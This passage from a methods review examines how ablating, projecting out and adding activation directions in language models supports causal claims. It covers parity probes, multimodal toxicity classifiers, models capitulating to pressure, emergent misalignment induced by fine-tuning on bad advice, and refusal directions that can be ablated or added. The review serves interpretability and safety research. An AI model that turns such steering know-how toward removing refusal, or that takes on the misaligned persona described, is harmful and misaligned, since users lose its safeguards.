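| The input barely extends along r | r·x is near zero at every edited layer and token | The edit hardly tested whether the model uses r on this input |
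| Later layers ignore the change | r·x is large, but the scores for the next token barely change | The input contains r without C, so r isn't specific to C |
| The test is too coarse | r·x is large and the token scores change, but the reported result doesn't | The edit affects this input after all |

To tell these apart, a researcher can record the projections and then compare the model's predictions on a fixed text with and without the edit. The comparison should use the probabilities of all possible next tokens, because these may change even when the top token stays the same. If the projections are near zero, the researcher can add some of r to the benign activations to see whether later layers respond to it.

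Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example of a low projection. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a small recurrent language model, to track whether the number of 1s in a string was odd or even. When Jiang ablated the direction that a classifier used to read this parity, the model lost only 0.02% of its accuracy. But the activations varied no more along this direction than along a random one, so the edit had little to remove. When Jiang removed 256 directions instead, the model lost 89% of its accuracy above chance.

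The direction was weak because Jiang rescaled every coordinate to the same spread before training the classifier, then converted the weights back. This gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. Jiang therefore doesn't interpret a single ablation unless the activations have at least three times as much variance along the direction as along a random one.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example of a change that later computation doesn't use, in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*. They studied implicit toxicity, where an image and a text are harmful only in combination. In LlavaGuard, a model for screening images, they ranked sparse autoencoder features by how strongly they responded to such combinations. Ablating the top feature had no measurable effect on a safety classifier they had trained on these features, because the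 classifier didn't use that feature.

Tiwari and colleagues' test is too coarse to detect some effects of an edit, because it counts only answers that switch between "True" and "False". It misses any edit that only shrinks the lead of one answer over the other. Ablation changed no answers in two of the twelve categories of statement. The researchers suggest that the leads were large in those categories, which they could check by comparing the leads before and after the edit. Benchmark scores can similarly stay stable even when an edit rewrites benign answers.

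The effects of ablating different features can also cancel out. Ablating the top 96 features from both rankings changed 31% of the answers, but ablating 126 changed only 10%, because the extra features pushed the answer the other way. If an answer stays the same after a large edit, the edit may therefore have had several effects that offset each other.

### When benign inputs change too

Sometimes an edit suppresses its target but isn't selective at all. Park and colleagues measured this in LlavaGuard and in Qwen3.5-9B, a general model that accepts images and text. At layer 24 of each model, they took the difference between the mean activations on implicitly toxic and benign inputs and projected it out. The safety classifier then gave the probability that an input was benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic.

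| Model | Fall in the "implicit" probability on toxic inputs | "Benign" probability on benign inputs, random edit | "Benign" probability on benign inputs, this edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.873 | 0.780 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.560 | 0.826 | 0.037 |

The edit looks ideal in LlavaGuard. In Qwen3.5 it suppressed the toxic signal but also made the classifier label nearly all benign inputs as implicitly toxic. A researcher who tested only toxic inputs would have thought the direction worked well in both models. The difference in means separates the groups on average in both models, so building r this way doesn't guarantee a selective edit.

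Overlap with the benign mean didn't predict the damage to benign predictions in LlavaGuard, although the zero point is a plausible cause because projection changes benign inputs that lie far from zero along r. Ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.87 with the benign mean left benign predictions intact, while ablating a feature with a cosine of only 0.13 destroyed them. In Dang and Ngo's results, by contrast, the overlap predicted how many more benign answers centering would preserve. The measurements are very different, however, because Dang and Ngo compared generated text.

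Selectivity also depended on how many features the researchers removed. In another test on LlavaGuard, they ranked only the features that the safety classifier read. Setting the top feature to zero made the classifier label every benign input as explicitly toxic. Removing the top four or eight suppressed the toxic signal and left predictions on benign inputs almost perfect. Removing 16 made the classifier label every benign input as explicitly toxic again, and removing 32 made it label them all as implicitly toxic. These abrupt changes suggest that the classifier may be unreliable on heavily edited features, which are unlike those it was trained on.

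These numbers are for the classifier, and the model's own output changed much less. Deleting features from LlavaGuard's internal representation lowered the probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero. But when Park and colleagues projected selected feature directions out while the model wrote its answers, the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe fell only from 95.5% to 92.0%. With a second judge, the share fell from 91.0% to 83.5%. Park and colleagues offer three explanations: the projection was a weaker edit, later computation may have compensated for it, and a yes-or-no judgement changes only if the answer crosses the judge's threshold for unsafe.

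### Why ablating one direction doesn't test necessity

The conclusion that the model needs C assumes that the edit made C unavailable. Jiang tested this assumption by fitting a new classifier to the edited activations. If the edit removed the information about C, the new classifier should fail.

Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks (tracking parity, combining a series of permutations, and counting the depth of nested brackets), with four training runs for each combination. After Jiang ablated one classifier direction, the accuracy of a new classifier stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 runs. On bracket depth, ablation reduced a transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, even though a new classifier could still identify the depth perfectly.

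Jiang explains this with a value y that appears twice in an activation, (y, y). If the classifier uses only the first coordinate, ablating its direction leaves (0, y), and a new classifier can read y from the second. If later layers depend on the first coordinate, the behaviour will collapse even though y is still present, but if they depend on the second, the edit will change nothing. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was available throughout.

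The example works because the direction came from a classifier. If y is either 0 or 1, the difference in means is (1, 1), and ablating it removes both copies. Ablating a difference in means gives this linear guardedness for any two-valued concept, so Jiang's objection applies most directly to classifier weights. Refitting is still a useful check on difference-in-means directions, because the information may remain at other tokens or layers, or in a form that only nonlinear classifiers can detect.

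Jiang then removed classifier directions one after another, as INLP does, until new classifiers failed or the number of directions reached a limit. On parity and permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed, but after repeated removal they lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. They lost at most 3.9% when the same number of random directions was removed.

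These random controls are much stricter than ablating one random direction. Jiang removed up to 100 of 128 dimensions, and a random span of that size contains on average 78% of an activation's squared length. The networks still tracked parity after losing most of their activation, provided the removed directions were random. The control was less clean for bracket depth, because removing 100 random directions also did damage. Removing 32 chosen directions reduced the transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

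Jiang acknowledges limits to the results. In most of the small networks, new classifiers still performed above chance after the procedure had removed its maximum of 100 directions. In the larger pretrained models, they fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The losses also varied widely between training runs. The method removes only what a linear classifier can read. In one run, after Jiang removed 23 directions, a new classifier could predict parity no better than chance, yet the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information.

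The effect of ablating a direction also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, a classifier predicted bracket depth best from the last layer, but ablating its direction reduced accuracy most four layers earlier, by 30 points. A researcher who tests r only at the layer where a classifier performs best could miss most of r's effect.

Ablation can show that a trained model relies on the component along r and doesn't compensate when that component is removed. It is harder to show that the model can't produce the behaviour without information about C, because the researcher must first remove that information everywhere the model could use it.

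### A rejected direction as a control

Aamir and Bin Adil used a direction that had failed validation as a negative control. They validated each direction before running any ablation, using questions left out of the fitting. In at least 70% of random pairs, the direction had to rank an episode where the model gave in above one where it held firm. It also had to beat a threshold from shuffled labels. If ablating a direction that failed these tests also reduced capitulation, the effect would probably come from disturbing the model in general.

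They ablated directions at every layer of three models. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Passed? | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.2% | no | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.8% | yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

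Ablation had a clear effect only in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, where it removed about a quarter of the capitulation. The rejected direction beat its shuffled-label threshold, so it carried some information about the outcome, but ablating it had no clear effect. A statistically significant classification result is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a direction.

The rejected direction, however, is a limited control. Its interval includes −4.8, so an effect as large as the one in the bigger model remains possible. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with an interval of roughly −8 to +3 assuming they are independent. The control also comes from a different model with different activations. A better control would use the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen and ablate directions fitted to shuffled labels, after checking that activations have similar projections on them.

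Aamir and Bin Adil claim only that the direction has a causal role in capitulation in this one model, where about three quarters of the behaviour remained after the edit. They didn't try adding the direction, which should increase capitulation if their account is right.

### Removing and adding the same subspace

Nadaf (2026) tested both removal and addition in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf looked for the cause in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one, so the answers' wording and topic couldn't explain the differences in activations. Nadaf then extracted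 a four-dimensional subspace from these differences at each of three layers.

Three interventions used this subspace:

- Projecting it out throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.
- Projecting it out only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, removed 36% of the misalignment. A random subspace removed none.
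- Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, rising with the dose to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length produced none.

Nadaf also tested whether the edit worked by weakening the model's usual assistant character, because the subspace overlapped with a direction for that character. When Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the projection during fine-tuning, the rate was still zero. This rules out that explanation, but others remain possible.

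The random control for addition is stronger than the random controls for removal, because removing a random four-dimensional subspace from 5,120-dimensional activations barely changes them. Nadaf notes that there is still no control that removes as much as the edit does.

Projection during fine-tuning also had a large side effect, which was that the model no longer gave the narrow bad advice the fine-tuning had taught it. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the edit removed misalignment or the model's ability to take on any bad character.

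In another experiment, Nadaf tried to separate the tendency to be misaligned from the ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf estimated a component for each, removed the portrayal component from the misalignment component, and ablated what was left. If misalignment had its own separable direction, this edit should reduce misalignment much more than it reduced the ability to portray bad characters. Selectivity was measured as the difference between the two reductions in standard units. This measure compared two behaviours, whereas most of the tests above compared two kinds of input.

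Selectivity was −0.23, with an interval that included zero (p = 0.43). The ability to portray bad characters fell slightly more than misalignment did. The test gave no evidence of a separable direction, but it had too little data to rule one out and covered only one way of editing the weights.

### What ablation, controls and restoration support together

Restoration can add a lot to the evidence from ablation, but only if it could fail. After ablating r, a researcher can add a fixed amount κ of it back:

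x′ = x − (r·x)r + κr

A useful test gives every activation the same κ, such as the average projection on inputs that normally produce the behaviour. If κ were each activation's own projection, the formula would return x unchanged, and the behaviour would reappear whatever r represented. If the behaviour returns with a shared κ, its loss probably came from the missing component along r rather than from general damage. If the behaviour also appears on inputs that don't normally produce it, setting this one component is enough to cause it.

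Affine concept editing, which controlled refusal in Llama 3, works in this way. If κ is large enough to push activations far outside their usual range, the edit can cause behaviour that the model would never produce through r on its own. At Nadaf's highest dose, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one, so the dose may exceed anything fine-tuning does.

Suppose that ablation weakens the behaviour, restoring a typical amount of r brings it back, and changes of similar size along other directions the model uses do neither. The strongest conclusion is then that, in this model, on inputs like those tested and at the edited layers, the component along r helps cause the behaviour. This is a substantial result, and a correlation between r and C couldn't establish it. Stronger claims need further evidence:

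| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| r represents C and not a correlate | Inputs that have C without the correlate, and the correlate without C |
| r has no role on benign inputs | Large projections on some benign inputs, with almost no change in the token scores |
| The behaviour requires information about C | Removal that defeats newly fitted classifiers, with a control of similar size |
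| r is the only cause | Ablation that eliminates the behaviour, and a search that finds no other effective direction |

In many models, ablating r reduces refusal and adding r increases it, although no one seems to have published the remaining control, which swaps the write vectors. This evidence supports the claim that r helps control refusal. It doesn't show that r represents harm, and Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately is a reason to doubt that it does. Wollschläger and colleagues also found several other directions that can control refusal.
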